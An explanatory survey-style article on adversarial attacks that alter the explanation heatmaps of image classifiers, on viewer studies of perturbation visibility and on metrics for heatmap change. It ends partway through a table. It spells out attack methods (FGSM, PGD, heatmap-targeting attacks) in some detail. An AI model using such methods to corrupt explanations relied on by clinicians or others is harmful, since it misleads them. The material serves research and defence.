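# Heatmap change and visibility in adversarial attacks on image classifiers

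## Heatmaps, perturbations and the two kinds of attack

An image classifier is a neural network that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a label such as "truck" or "dog". People can't read the reason for a label from the network's internal weights, so researchers have devised methods that overlay the picture with a heatmap showing how much each pixel or region contributed to the output. An adversarial attack adds a small, calculated change to the picture, called a perturbation. The first such attacks were meant to make the classifier return a wrong label, while later ones are meant to change the heatmap. A larger perturbation can change the heatmap more, but people are also more likely to notice it.

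Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, attacked a photograph that SqueezeNet, a compact classifier trained on ImageNet photos, correctly labels "trailer truck". They changed no pixel value by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The label stayed the same, but with all three heatmap methods they tried on the picture, the focus of the heatmap moved to a cloud above the truck, a region they had picked in advance. Newer models behave similarly. Babadi and Karimipour (2026), in *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, attacked CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and kept its prediction of "bench" while moving the heatmap from the bench to the background.

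### Class scores and gradients

The network computes a class score for each possible class and labels the image with the highest-scoring one. A last step, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Scores of 5 for truck, 3 for car and 1 for dog become probabilities of roughly 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02.

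Heatmap methods usually work from a class's raw score rather than its probability. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, preferred the raw score when they generated images to suit a class, because lowering the scores of other classes can be enough to raise the probability of "truck".

If the value of one pixel rises very slightly and the others stay fixed, the change in the truck score divided by the change in the pixel is the derivative of the score with respect to that pixel. The gradient, written $\nabla_x S_c(x)$ for a picture $x$ and a class $c$, is the list of these derivatives for all pixels. Backpropagation, also used to compute the weight updates during training, computes the whole list in one backward pass through the network.

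Simonyan and colleagues motivated the use of gradients with a linear classifier, where the score is a weighted sum of the pixels and the size of each weight directly gives the importance of its pixel. A deep network is far from linear. Close to any one picture, though, a linear function approximates it, and the gradient supplies the weights:

$$S_c(x+\delta) \approx S_c(x) + \nabla_x S_c(x)^\top \delta$$

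Here $\delta$ is the perturbation. A gradient of large magnitude marks a pixel where a slight change would move the score a lot.

### How five methods produce a heatmap

The **gradient map** is the simplest. It shows the absolute value of the gradient at each pixel and, for colour pictures, the largest such value across the three colour channels. These maps are fine-grained and tend to be noisy. They can also miss important pixels because of saturation. A pixel may already have raised the score so much that increasing its value slightly makes no further difference. Its gradient is then close to zero, even though the pixel contributed a lot to the score.

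Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed **integrated gradients** in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), partly to deal with this. The method moves in a straight line from a baseline, such as an all-black image, to the real picture, and averages each pixel's gradient along the way. It then multiplies that average by the pixel's change from its baseline value. These contributions add up to the difference between the picture's score and the baseline's score, a property called completeness.

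**Grad-CAM** works with the feature maps inside the network rather than the pixels. Feature maps are small grids of numbers produced by a convolutional layer, and each map responds to some visual pattern. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, describes the method in three steps. Grad-CAM first computes the gradient of the class score with respect to each feature map, usually in the last convolutional layer. It then averages each gradient over all positions to get one importance weight per map. Finally, it multiplies each map by its weight, adds up the results and keeps only the positive values of the sum. The resulting heatmap is coarse, and software stretches it to the size of the picture.

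**Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP)** assigns all the relevance to one class at the output and passes it backwards layer by layer. Each unit receives relevance from the units it fed into, in proportion to its contribution to them. The relevance that reaches the pixels forms the heatmap.

DeepLIFT, a relative of LRP, compares the picture with a reference input and distributes relevance according to how much each unit's activation differs between the two. *eXIAA* (Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo, 2025) describes **DeepLIFT SHAP** as repeating this for a set of references and averaging the results. The average approximates the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together.

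These methods can give different heatmaps for the same network and image, so any measurement of heatmap change is specific to the method used.

### The size of a perturbation

A perturbation is a long list of numbers, and a norm boils the list down to a single size. The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute changes. The ℓ2 norm squares the changes, adds the squares and takes the square root, which is ordinary straight-line distance. The ℓ∞ norm (also called the max norm) is the largest single change. For a grey picture of four pixels:

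| Change to the four pixels | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, −4, 0, 0 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| 4, 4, −4, 4 | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| 10, 0, 0, 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The second change is the largest by ℓ1 and the third is the largest by ℓ2 and ℓ∞, so "a bigger perturbation" is ambiguous without a specified norm.

Most of the attacks discussed here limit the ℓ∞ norm of the perturbation δ. They require $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$, which means no pixel value may change by more than the perturbation budget ε. Ghorbani and colleagues chose this norm because it tightly controls each individual value. It does not limit how many pixels change, and it is at best a proxy for what a person would notice.

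Papers write ε on different scales. The truck attack had a budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale. Software often divides pixel values by 255 first, and the same budget is then written as 8/255, or about 0.031. Some networks use a third scale, which can mislead readers. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, fooled the classifier GoogLeNet with ε = 0.007. On GoogLeNet's own scale, that is one step of an ordinary 8-bit image, the smallest change such an image can store, though it would be almost two steps on the 0–1 scale.

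### FGSM and PGD

Goodfellow and colleagues made that perturbation with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). The method uses the network's loss, $L(\theta, x, y)$, a number that grows as the network gives less probability to the correct label $y$. Training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to bring the loss down. FGSM leaves the weights alone and adjusts the picture to push the loss up:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

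The sign function keeps only the sign of each derivative, not its size. If the gradient of the loss at four pixels is 0.2, −0.05, 0 and 1.3, and ε is 8, the pixels change by 8, −8, 0 and 8. Every pixel with a non-zero gradient therefore changes by ε, the maximum allowed, even where this barely increases the loss.

Such small steps work because there are so many of them. For a linear unit with *n* inputs whose weights have an average magnitude of *m*, the attack shifts the output by ε*mn*, which grows with the number of pixels even though no pixel moves by more than ε. In the 2014 experiments, an ε of 0.25 on the 0–1 scale gave a simple classifier of handwritten digits an error rate of 99.9%. People could still read the digits, which are almost pure black and white. According to *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), a larger ε generally makes FGSM succeed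 more often and may make the change easier to see.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

where α is the length of one step, $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of allowed perturbations and $\Pi$ is the projection, which returns a picture that has strayed outside the set to the nearest allowed one. With an ℓ∞ budget the projection is just clipping. Take a pixel with the value 100, a budget of 8 and a step of 2. Four steps upwards bring it to 108. A fifth would bring it to 110, and the projection puts it back at 108. Here ε sets a ceiling on the total change, while α sets the pace. The attack also recomputes the gradient after every step, so a pixel can turn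 round halfway, which a single FGSM step does not permit. One step of length ε from the original picture is FGSM again.

Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from many random starting points within the perturbation budget, and the loss levelled off at similar values each time. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better.

The truck attack works the same way, except that Ghorbani and colleagues replaced the loss with a measure of heatmap change. They first scaled the heatmap so that its scores summed to one, then had the attack increase the share inside the cloud. They ran such attacks for 300 steps of 0.5 each, clipping every pixel to within 8 of its original value, so a pixel could reach its limit after 16 steps. They kept the picture with the largest heatmap change among all those produced along the way that still had the original label.

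### Attacks that keep the label and attacks that change it

The truck case is an attack on an explanation. In their survey, Baniecki and Biecek (2023), in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, write $f$ for the classifier and $g$ for the explanation, and define the attack by two conditions:

$$f(x') \approx f(x) \quad \text{and} \quad g(f, x') \neq g(f, x)$$

The older kind of attack only has to achieve $f(x') \neq f(x)$. When the label stays the same and the picture looks the same, people reading the heatmap have no reason to expect a different explanation, so any change in it counts as damage to what they conclude from the map. Ghorbani and colleagues attribute the fragility to the network rather than the gradient map, which correctly gives the network's sensitivity at both pictures. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of heatmap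 methods, still lists their finding as a result for gradient maps and Grad-CAM, though it relies on the earlier constructions and adds no new proof.

Heidarizadeh, Hatfield and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Adversarial Attacks on Coarse-to-Fine Classifiers*, want the heatmap to change for a different reason. They offer the change as insight into which features the classifier relies on, and this is what makes their attack explainable. Their classifier first sorts a picture into one of eight broad categories and then into a finer class. In their main example, the attack changes the broad category of a picture of a car with a person inside from "vehicle" to "clothes". It works directly on the LRP heatmaps, lowering the positive relevance for "vehicle" and raising it for "clothes", so that relevance moves from the car to the person. They ran the attack with ε at 10, 20 and 40 on the 0–255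 scale and judged that explainability improved as ε increased.

The idea has precedents. *Attack to Fool and Explain Deep Networks* (Akhtar, Jalwana and colleagues, 2021) had already turned a label-changing attack into a tool for interpreting visual models. Baniecki and Biecek also note that adversarial examples are close to counterfactual explanations, which change an input to interpret the model rather than deceive it.

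Whether more heatmap change at a larger budget is good or bad therefore depends on the kind of attack. If the label stays the same, a larger budget lets an attacker make the explanation less trustworthy, and a defender wants the heatmap to stay unchanged at every budget. If the attack is meant to explain, its designer wants the heatmap to change, so the extra change from a larger budget is an advantage.

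How far a heatmap moves does not show which of the two has happened. Babadi and Karimipour compared their label-keeping attack, at ε = 4/255, with FGSM and PGD at 128/255, and measured the overlap between the highest-scoring patches before and after (1 means the same patches). In their airplane example, the label-keeping attack left an overlap of 0.225, while FGSM and PGD changed the label and left overlaps of 0.15 to 0.20. The conventional attacks therefore moved the heatmap slightly further, with an ε 32 times as large, though they were not designed to explain the classifier. A heatmap that moves along with the label needs further evidence before it counts as insight. *Input-Dependent Fisher Information for Local Sensitivity Analysis of Medical Image Classifiers* (2026), which tests medical classifiers with FGSM, makes the similar point that a change in the map under attack shows sensitivity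 to that perturbation but does not by itself show that the map is faithful to the classifier's reasons.

In *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples*, Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2021) point out another kind of attack, one that changes the label but leaves the explanation unchanged.

Medicine is the usual example of why these attacks matter. Ghorbani and colleagues imagine a pathology image that the classifier correctly calls malignant, but with a heatmap that points to the wrong section, and a doctor who uses the heatmap to decide where to take a biopsy. Pesce and colleagues imagine a clinician who infers the wrong cause of a disease from a corrupted explanation and prescribes the wrong treatment. In both hypothetical cases, checking only the label would not reveal the problem. An explainable attack could in principle help the same clinician by showing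 which parts of a scan would change the diagnosis, but only if the classifier uses the highlighted regions. Vadillo and colleagues add a worse scenario, in which a doctor has misread a scan that the classifier gets right, and the attacker changes the classifier's answer to agree with the doctor.

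## When a change to an image becomes visible

The budget ε caps how far any pixel value may move, but it does not measure whether anyone will notice the change. Testing that with viewers is slow, so papers on adversarial attacks often report a substitute, such as a norm or an image-similarity score. A norm can show that no pixel moved by more than a stated amount. An image-similarity score can rank perturbations by how much they disturb a picture, including in ways that a norm misses. Only a test with viewers shows how often people notice, and its result holds for the pictures, task and people in that test.

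Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, write $d^*(x, x')$ for how different two images look to a person. Two images are indistinguishable if $d^*$ is below a threshold, which may differ from image to image. Nobody can compute $d^*$ directly, so any formula for perceptibility only approximates it.

### What a norm leaves out

Suppose every pixel in a grey patch has the value 100. One perturbation raises every pixel by 8. Another raises a random half of the pixels by 8 and lowers the rest by 8. The two perturbations have the same ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms, but the first produces a slightly lighter grey and the second produces grain. Some papers divide the norm of the perturbation by the norm of the image, but this doesn't distinguish the two either, because the divisor is the same for both.

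Norms can also overstate how visible a change is. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel greatly changes the pixel values along sharp edges, but hardly anyone would notice. Laidlaw and colleagues give blurring and spatial shifts like this one as cases where the ℓ2 distance doesn't match human vision, and say that such mismatches motivated the similarity scores.

### SSIM

Zhou Wang and colleagues introduced the structural similarity index (SSIM) in 2004. It compares two pictures through small windows. For a window $x$ in the original and the same window $y$ in the changed picture,

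$$\mathrm{SSIM}(x,y) = \frac{2\mu_x\mu_y + C_1}{\mu_x^2 + \mu_y^2 + C_1} \times \frac{2\sigma_{xy} + C_2}{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 + C_2}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average pixel value in a window, $\sigma^2$ is the variance, and $\sigma_{xy}$ is the covariance, which is high when the two windows get lighter and darker in the same places. The terms with $\mu$ compare brightness, and those with $\sigma$ compare contrast and pattern. $C_1$ and $C_2$ are small constants that keep the fractions stable when a window is nearly black or nearly flat; on the 0–255 scale they are usually about 6.5 and 58.5. The score for the whole picture is the average over all windows, and a score of 1 means the pictures are identical. Researchers also apply SSIM to pairs of heatmaps, where it measures heatmap change instead of perceptibility.

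On the grey patch, SSIM is 0.997 for the even brightening and 0.48 for the grain. SSIM therefore distinguishes two perturbations that have the same size under all three norms.

### LPIPS

Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS), which Richard Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2018, compares what happens inside a neural network when it processes each picture. The network is an ordinary image classifier such as AlexNet. At every position in a layer, the network produces a list of activations, one for each channel (each visual pattern that the layer responds to). LPIPS scales this list to length one. It then divides each layer's activations by the square root of the layer's width times its height, so that layers with large grids do not dominate, and joins all the layers into one long vector:

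$$\phi(x) = \left(\frac{\hat g_1(x)}{\sqrt{w_1h_1}}, \ldots, \frac{\hat g_L(x)}{\sqrt{w_Lh_L}}\right), \qquad d(x_1,x_2) = \|\phi(x_1)-\phi(x_2)\|_2$$

Because of the scaling, only the relative sizes of the activations at each position affect the distance. For example, if two channels at some position have activations of 3 and 4, the scaled values are 0.6 and 0.8. If a perturbation doubles the activations to 6 and 8, the scaled values stay the same and the position adds nothing to the distance. If it swaps them to 4 and 3, the scaled lists differ by about 0.28.

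Zhang and colleagues also fitted weights to human judgements, but found that the distance works well without them. Laidlaw and colleagues used the version without weights. LPIPS values depend on the network used to compute them. In Laidlaw and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, the same set of attacked images had an average LPIPS of 1.13 with AlexNet and 0.88 with a ResNet-50 trained to resist attacks, so an LPIPS of 0.1 in one paper may not be equivalent to 0.1 in another.

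LPIPS is also awkward to use here because it measures the effect of an adversarial attack with the kind of network that such attacks fool.

### One second per picture

Laidlaw and colleagues tested how well such scores match human judgement on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Participants saw one picture for one second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second, and a second picture for one second, then said whether the two pictures were the same or different. Each pair was either a photograph from a 100-class subset of ImageNet and an attacked version of it, or two identical pictures. Participants gave about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs. They called 4.1% of the identical pairs different, which is the false-alarm rate.

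The study covered seven attacks, each at three limits. The table gives the share of pairs that people called different for six of them.

| Attack | Limits | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 2, 4 and 8 on the 0–255 scale | 7% | 11% | 39% |
| ℓ2 | 600, 1,200 and 2,400 on the same scale | 8% | 12% | 51% |
| StAdv, which shifts pixels slightly | 0.025, 0.05 and 0.1 | 8% | 17% | 37% |
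| ReColorAdv, which changes colours | 0.03, 0.06 and 0.12 | 14% | 42% | 75% |
| PPGD, a version of PGD limited by LPIPS | 0.25, 0.5 and 1 | 7% | 9% | 25% |
| LPA, another attack limited by LPIPS | 0.25, 0.5 and 1 | 14% | 27% | 45% |

With an ℓ∞ budget of 2, people's detection rate was only slightly above the false-alarm rate. Raising the budget from 2 to 4 added 4 percentage points to the detection rate, and raising it from 4 to 8 added 28, so visibility does not rise in proportion to the budget over this range.

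Laidlaw and colleagues then compared these shares with the average distance between the pictures for each attack. LPIPS computed with AlexNet had a correlation of 0.94 with human judgement, and a normally trained ResNet-50 did almost as well. Even distances from a network with random weights matched human judgement better than ℓ2 did. These results are fairly direct behavioural evidence against using pixel norms to measure visibility. Laidlaw and colleagues also cite a 2018 viewer study by Mahmood Sharif, Lujo Bauer and Michael Reiter as showing that limits on norms poorly approximate what people perceive.

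There is less evidence against SSIM. Laidlaw and colleagues included it in the same comparison and chose AlexNet-based LPIPS as the best proxy for human judgement. That favours LPIPS for these attacks but doesn't show that SSIM is useless.

The 0.94 is a correlation between averages for whole groups of images, so it doesn't show how well LPIPS predicts whether a person will notice the change in one particular photograph. The two attacks limited by LPIPS also differed greatly in visibility under the same limits. With a limit of 1, people noticed the change in 25% of the PPGD pairs and 45% of the LPA pairs. PPGD may have stayed further below the limit, or LPA, the stronger attack, may have found changes that people can see but that barely change AlexNet's activations. Either way, an LPIPS limit, like an ε, does not determine how visible a change will be.

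The study also measured how often each attack succeeded, and the more visible attack was not always the stronger one. PPGD with a limit of 0.5 succeeded 68.6% of the time, and people noticed the change in 9% of the pairs. The ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 4 succeeded 44.3% of the time, and people noticed the change in 11%. The comparison is rough because each attack faced a classifier trained to resist it. Still, it suggests that an attacker can make an attack stronger by shaping the perturbation better as well as by making it larger.

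### Single pictures and ratings

In practice, a person who sees an attacked image usually has no original to compare it with. Redgrave and Czajka (2025) tested people in conditions closer to this in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*. They showed 330 people, recruited through the survey platform Prolific, 50 bird images each and asked whether each image had been perturbed. The images, 224 pixels on a side, were five versions of each of ten photographs, the original and four perturbed with ε at 1, 2, 4 and 8 on the 0–255 scale.

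People correctly identified more than 80% of the images at ε = 8 and a majority at ε = 4. They did poorly at ε = 1 and ε = 2. Redgrave and Czajka report that people almost always missed minimally perturbed images.

Four in five of these pictures were perturbed, and a participant who always answered "perturbed" would have detected them all. The low detection rate at ε = 1 rules this out as the main explanation, because people answering that way would have caught even the faintest perturbations.

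Redgrave and Czajka conclude that even untrained people can identify the cause of most failures at ε = 8. This seems a bit strong to me, because the design gave participants considerable help. Before starting, they saw an unperturbed image next to one at ε = 8, so they knew what to look for. They also saw all five versions of the same bird and could compare them from memory. A doctor with no reason to suspect that a scan has been altered would presumably notice less.

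In *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation*, Shah, Jain and colleagues (2019) tested how strongly people notice a difference when they can see both versions of an image. The attacks targeted networks that locate a person's joints, not classifiers. Thirty-six people viewed 31 pairs, with the original on the left and the attacked version on the right, and rated the difference in each pair as 1 (not perceptible), 2 (perceptible but not annoying) or 3 (perceptible and annoying). The mean rating was almost the same at ε = 1 and ε = 2, reached 1.96 at ε = 8 and rose to 2.54 at ε = 16. The difference therefore goes from mild to marked somewhere between ε = 8 and ε = 16.

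Shah and colleagues also convert the ratings into probabilities, but these are less reliable because they treated the scores as normally distributed. They report a 36.65% chance that a person finds the difference annoying at ε = 32. Yet the mean rating there is 2.86, and since the only options were 1, 2 and 3, at least 86% of the ratings must have been 3. The means allow a cruder but safer estimate. At ε = 8, the mean rating was 1.96, so people saw a difference in between 48% and 96% of ratings. The lower figure assumes they rated every visible difference 3, and the higher figure assumes they rated every one 2.

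### Why the tests disagree

| ε (0–255 scale) | Called "different" after one second each | Called "perturbed" when shown singly | Mean rating side by side (1–3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.1% | – | – |
| 1 | – | almost always missed | 1.14 |
| 2 | 7% | poor detection | 1.15 |
| 4 | 11% | a majority | 1.44 |
| 8 | 39% | over 80% | 1.96 |
| 16 | – | – | 2.54 |
| 32 | – | – | 2.86 |

At ε = 8, the share of people who noticed the change was about twice as high in the bird survey as in the timed test, even though people in the timed test saw the original image, which should probably have helped.

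The time limit probably explains much of this. One second is enough to recognise a scene but not to search it for grain, and the blank screen removes the flicker that would otherwise reveal a change when one picture replaces another. Redgrave and Czajka describe no time limit. The question also affects what people look for. "Are these the same?" prompts them to compare the contents of two pictures, while "Has someone perturbed this?", asked after they have seen a perturbed example, prompts them to look for a specific kind of grain. Small differences are easiest to spot when the pictures are side by side, because people don't have to rely on memory. However, a rating scale doesn't separate whether people see the difference from whether they mind it.

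The tests also used different photographs and attacked different networks, so the task may not explain the whole gap. An experiment that used the same images and varied only the task would show how much of the gap is due to the task.

Whether the attacks in the previous section count as invisible depends on the test. The truck attack by Ghorbani and colleagues had a budget of 8. If its perturbation is about as conspicuous as those in the viewer tests, most people would miss it in a one-second glance, but most would notice it if told to look for tampering. The label-keeping attack by Babadi and Karimipour, with a budget of 4, is harder to spot in every test. The explainable attack by Heidarizadeh and colleagues starts at a budget of 10, which is above the level that people noticed in over 80% of the bird survey's answers.

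### Similarity scores at common budgets

Above ε = 8, viewer tests are scarce, and similarity scores have to fill the gap. Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *RAID*, built a large collection of attacked images for testing software that detects AI-generated pictures. They measured how far each attacked image was from its clean version, with these averages and standard deviations:

| ε | LPIPS (0 = identical) | SSIM (1 = identical) |
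|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 0.09 ± 0.07 | 0.85 ± 0.07 |
| 16/255 | 0.24 ± 0.13 | 0.63 ± 0.12 |
| 32/255 | 0.40 ± 0.16 | 0.47 ± 0.13 |

Both scores get steadily worse, most steeply between 8 and 16. Shah and colleagues' ratings also rose most over that step, though the two studies used different images. Eddoubi and colleagues write that a low LPIPS supports a claim of low measured distortion but not a claim that people can't see the perturbation, so they decline to call any of their perturbations imperceptible.

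Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) take a similar position on 8/255, the most common budget, in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*. They attacked four models that answer questions about images and found an average LPIPS of 0.067 and SSIM of 0.892. They call the perturbation small but make "no claim of invisibility", since it is perceptible on close inspection in a minority of images.

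For comparison, they also measured two harmless operations. Saving a picture as a high-quality JPEG gave an LPIPS of 0.006 and an SSIM of 0.967, so the attack disturbs a picture much more than ordinary compression does. Cropping two pixels and resizing the picture gave an LPIPS of 0.074, about the same as the attack, but an SSIM of only 0.696. That SSIM is worse than the attack's and not far from the 0.63 that Eddoubi and colleagues found at 16/255. SSIM compares the same window in both pictures, so it drops when the content moves slightly, even if nothing else has changed. This makes it reasonable for comparing pixel-wise perturbations with each other, but bad for comparing them with a shift.

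### Why one ε does not mean one visibility

Individual images can differ greatly from the averages. In RAID, the standard deviation of LPIPS at 8/255 is almost as large as the mean. Khanmohammadi and colleagues used a budget of 8/255 throughout, yet their most disturbed image had an LPIPS of 0.385, nearly six times their average and close to RAID's average at 32/255.

Texture is one reason. Grain that stands out in a clear sky disappears on gravel or fur, an effect that vision scientists call masking. The SSIM formula includes a version of it. Suppose that a perturbation moves each pixel in a window up or down by ε at random, unrelated to the pattern already there. The variance of the window then grows by ε², while the average and the covariance stay the same, and the formula reduces to

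$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{2\sigma^2 + C_2}{2\sigma^2 + \epsilon^2 + C_2}$$

where σ² is the variance of the original window. If the window has strong texture, σ² is large and ε² hardly matters. If it is flat, ε² only has to compete with the constant $C_2$. For a perfectly flat window and a textured one with a standard deviation of 40, the formula gives:

| ε | Flat window | Textured window |
|---|---|---|
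| 2 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| 16 | 0.19 | 0.93 |

The textured window at ε = 16 scores about the same as the flat one at ε = 2. The same perturbation can therefore be much easier to see in a photograph of a bird against an empty sky than in one of a bird in a hedge, and any single threshold for visibility is an average over the kinds of pictures in the test.

The other reason is that an attack can spread its perturbation evenly or concentrate it. An ℓ∞ bound limits concentration, because no pixel may change by more than ε. An ℓ1 bound limits only the total change, so the attack can change some pixels more than others. In *Don't Waste the Noise*, Shirian and Vadaei (2026) studied how best to distribute that total. They allowed an average change of 4 per pixel value on the 0–255 scale, with a separate cap of around 12 on each location. Their attack computes the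 gradient of the correct class's score, much as a gradient map does, and favours pixels where that gradient is large.

The guided attack raised the success rate by 2.5 to 17.7 percentage points over the best of three standard attacks under the same limits, across ten combinations of classifier and dataset. The standard attacks put about 11% of their perturbation into the most important tenth of the picture, which is close to an even spread, while the guided attack put 19% to 30% there. If the guided attack uses the whole budget, the average change in that tenth rises from a little over 4 to about 8 to 12, while the average over the whole picture stays at 4. In the timed viewer test, raising the budget from 4 to 8 increased the share of people who noticed from 11% to 39%, though those perturbations could cover the whole picture.

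The effect on SSIM depends on where the perturbation goes. For a picture with one flat half and one textured half, as in the table above, changing every pixel by 4 gives an average SSIM of 0.89. Moving the whole perturbation into the flat half, at 8 per pixel, lowers the average to 0.74, and moving it into the textured half raises it to 0.99. An attack that follows the classifier's gradient does not account for texture, so it can change smooth areas as easily as rough ones.

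Averaging SSIM over windows can hide a conspicuous change in one part of an image. If both halves of the image are flat, moving from a change of 8 everywhere to a change of 16 in one half raises the average SSIM from 0.48 to 0.59, because the other half is now untouched. But the change in the altered half is twice as strong, and a viewer needs only one conspicuous patch to notice it. For attacks that concentrate on the regions a heatmap highlights, a map of SSIM by window is more informative than the average, and a test with viewers is better still.

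## How the change in a heatmap is measured

The trade-off depends on visibility and on how much the heatmap changes. Researchers measure this change by comparing the heatmap of the original picture with that of the perturbed one. They use several formulas, which can give very different results for the same pair of heatmaps.

Take an invented heatmap of five identical rows with five pixels each. Its highest scores form a vertical ridge in the third column, as they might over a lamp post. This is one row of the original and of two changed versions:

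| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 3 | 12 | 4 | 0 |
| Shifted one pixel to the right | 0 | 1 | 3 | 12 | 4 |
| Ridge moved to the edge | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 12 |

The scores in each map add up to 100. In the second version, every score has moved by one pixel, and in the third, columns 3 and 5 are swapped.

### Six measures on one small map

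Top-k overlap is the share of the *k* highest-scoring pixels that remain among the *k* highest after the heatmap changes. With *k* = 5, the top pixels fill column 3 before the shift and column 4 after it, so the overlap is 0. With *k* = 10 it is 0.5, and with *k* = 15 it is 0.67. Because the overlap depends so much on *k*, *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026), which compares heatmaps from different trained models, reports it for the top 5%, 10%, 20% and 25%.

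Spearman rank correlation replaces each score with its rank and compares the ranks. For *n* pixels without ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where *d* is the change in a pixel's rank. From lowest to highest, the ranks in the original row are 2, 3, 5, 4, 1, and after the shift they are 1, 2, 3, 5, 4. The squared differences add up to 16, so ρ is 1 − 96/120 = 0.2. The whole map gives the same value because its rows are identical. Every pixel counts equally here, so reshuffling hundreds of unimportant background pixels can lower ρ even if the important ones stay put.

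*Certified $\ell_2$ Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024) describes Kendall's rank correlation as the proportion of pixel pairs that have the same order in both maps, which is 6 out of 10 in this row. The usual version subtracts the proportion of pairs in the opposite order, which gives 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2.

Pearson correlation uses the scores themselves. It subtracts each map's average score and measures whether the same pixels tend to lie above or below average in both maps. For the shift, the correlation is 7/90, or about 0.08. Cosine similarity does not subtract the averages and gives 0.51 for the same two maps.

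Mean squared error averages the squared differences between scores. It is 33.2 here, but it would be 0.00332 if the scores added up to 1 instead of 100, so it means little unless the scale is given. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, made every heatmap sum to 1 before computing mean squared error, Pearson correlation and SSIM. They also compared the manipulated heatmap with a target they had chosen, such as the heatmap of a cat for a picture of a dog. High similarity in their results therefore means the attack succeeded.

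Summed absolute change is the sum of the absolute differences between the original and changed maps, divided by the total of the original map. For the shift, the absolute differences in each row add up to 24 and the original values add up to 20, so the change is 120%.

The displacement of the centre of mass is the distance between the two maps' average pixel positions, with each pixel weighted by its score. The centre moves from column 2.95 to column 3.95.

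| Measure | No change | Shifted one pixel | Ridge moved to the edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-5 overlap | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Spearman correlation | 1 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| Pearson correlation | 1 | 0.08 | −0.60 |
| Mean squared error | 0 | 33.2 | 57.6 |
| Summed absolute change | 0% | 120% | 120% |
| Displacement of the centre | 0 | 1.0 pixel | 1.2 pixels |

Top-5 overlap and summed absolute change do not distinguish the small shift from the jump to the edge. One pixel is a fifth of this grid's width, but less than half a percent of the width of a 224-pixel-wide picture. After a one-pixel shift in such a picture, a viewer would see practically the same heatmap, yet the top-k overlap of a ridge one pixel wide would still drop to 0. This affects fine-grained gradient maps more than Grad-CAM maps, whose broad blobs overlap almost completely after such a shift.

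### What people see

Ghorbani and colleagues found that the distance the centre of mass moved agreed best with the change people perceive in a heatmap. One of their attacks moves the centre of mass as far as possible, and another lowers the scores of the top *k* pixels. The two did similar damage by rank correlation and top-1000 overlap, but the centre attack changed the heatmaps more visibly. Random noise disturbed only local pockets and left the overall shape of the maps largely intact. Ghorbani and colleagues give no correlation coefficient for the claim about perception and describe no survey of viewers, so it is probably their own judgement of the maps.

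The measure can also miss a large change. If a heatmap's whole score is in the middle column and an attack moves half of it to the left edge and half to the right, the centre does not move, even though the middle column has no score left.

### The local-shift objection

Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*, argue that top-k overlap and rank correlations make heatmaps look more fragile than they are, because these measures penalise even a shift of one or two pixels. Their remedy, called LENS (short for "locality-sensitive"), also counts near misses. Let $S$ be the top *k* pixels before the perturbation and $T$ the top *k* after it. $N_w(S)$ contains every pixel in a square window reaching *w* pixels in each direction from a pixel in $S$. The two LENS scores are

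$$\frac{|N_w(S)\cap T|}{k} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{|S\cap N_w(T)|}{k}$$

The first is the share of new top pixels that lie close to an old one, and the second is the share of old top pixels that lie close to a new one. For the invented map with *w* = 1, both are 1 after the shift and 0 after the jump to the edge, which matches how a viewer would judge the two changes. With *w* = 2, the windows cover the whole map, so both are 1 even after the jump.

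For rank correlations, the remedy is to first replace each score with the average over its window. After the shift, the Spearman correlation of a middle row is 0.20 without averaging and 0.41 with averaging at *w* = 1.

Kamath and colleagues tested the scores on integrated gradients, using random noise and the top-k attack by Ghorbani and colleagues. The pictures were 28 pixels wide in Fashion-MNIST (clothes), 128 in Flower and 227 in ImageNet. The table gives both LENS scores where they differ after rounding.

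| Dataset | Perturbation | Top-k overlap | LENS |
|---|---|---|---|
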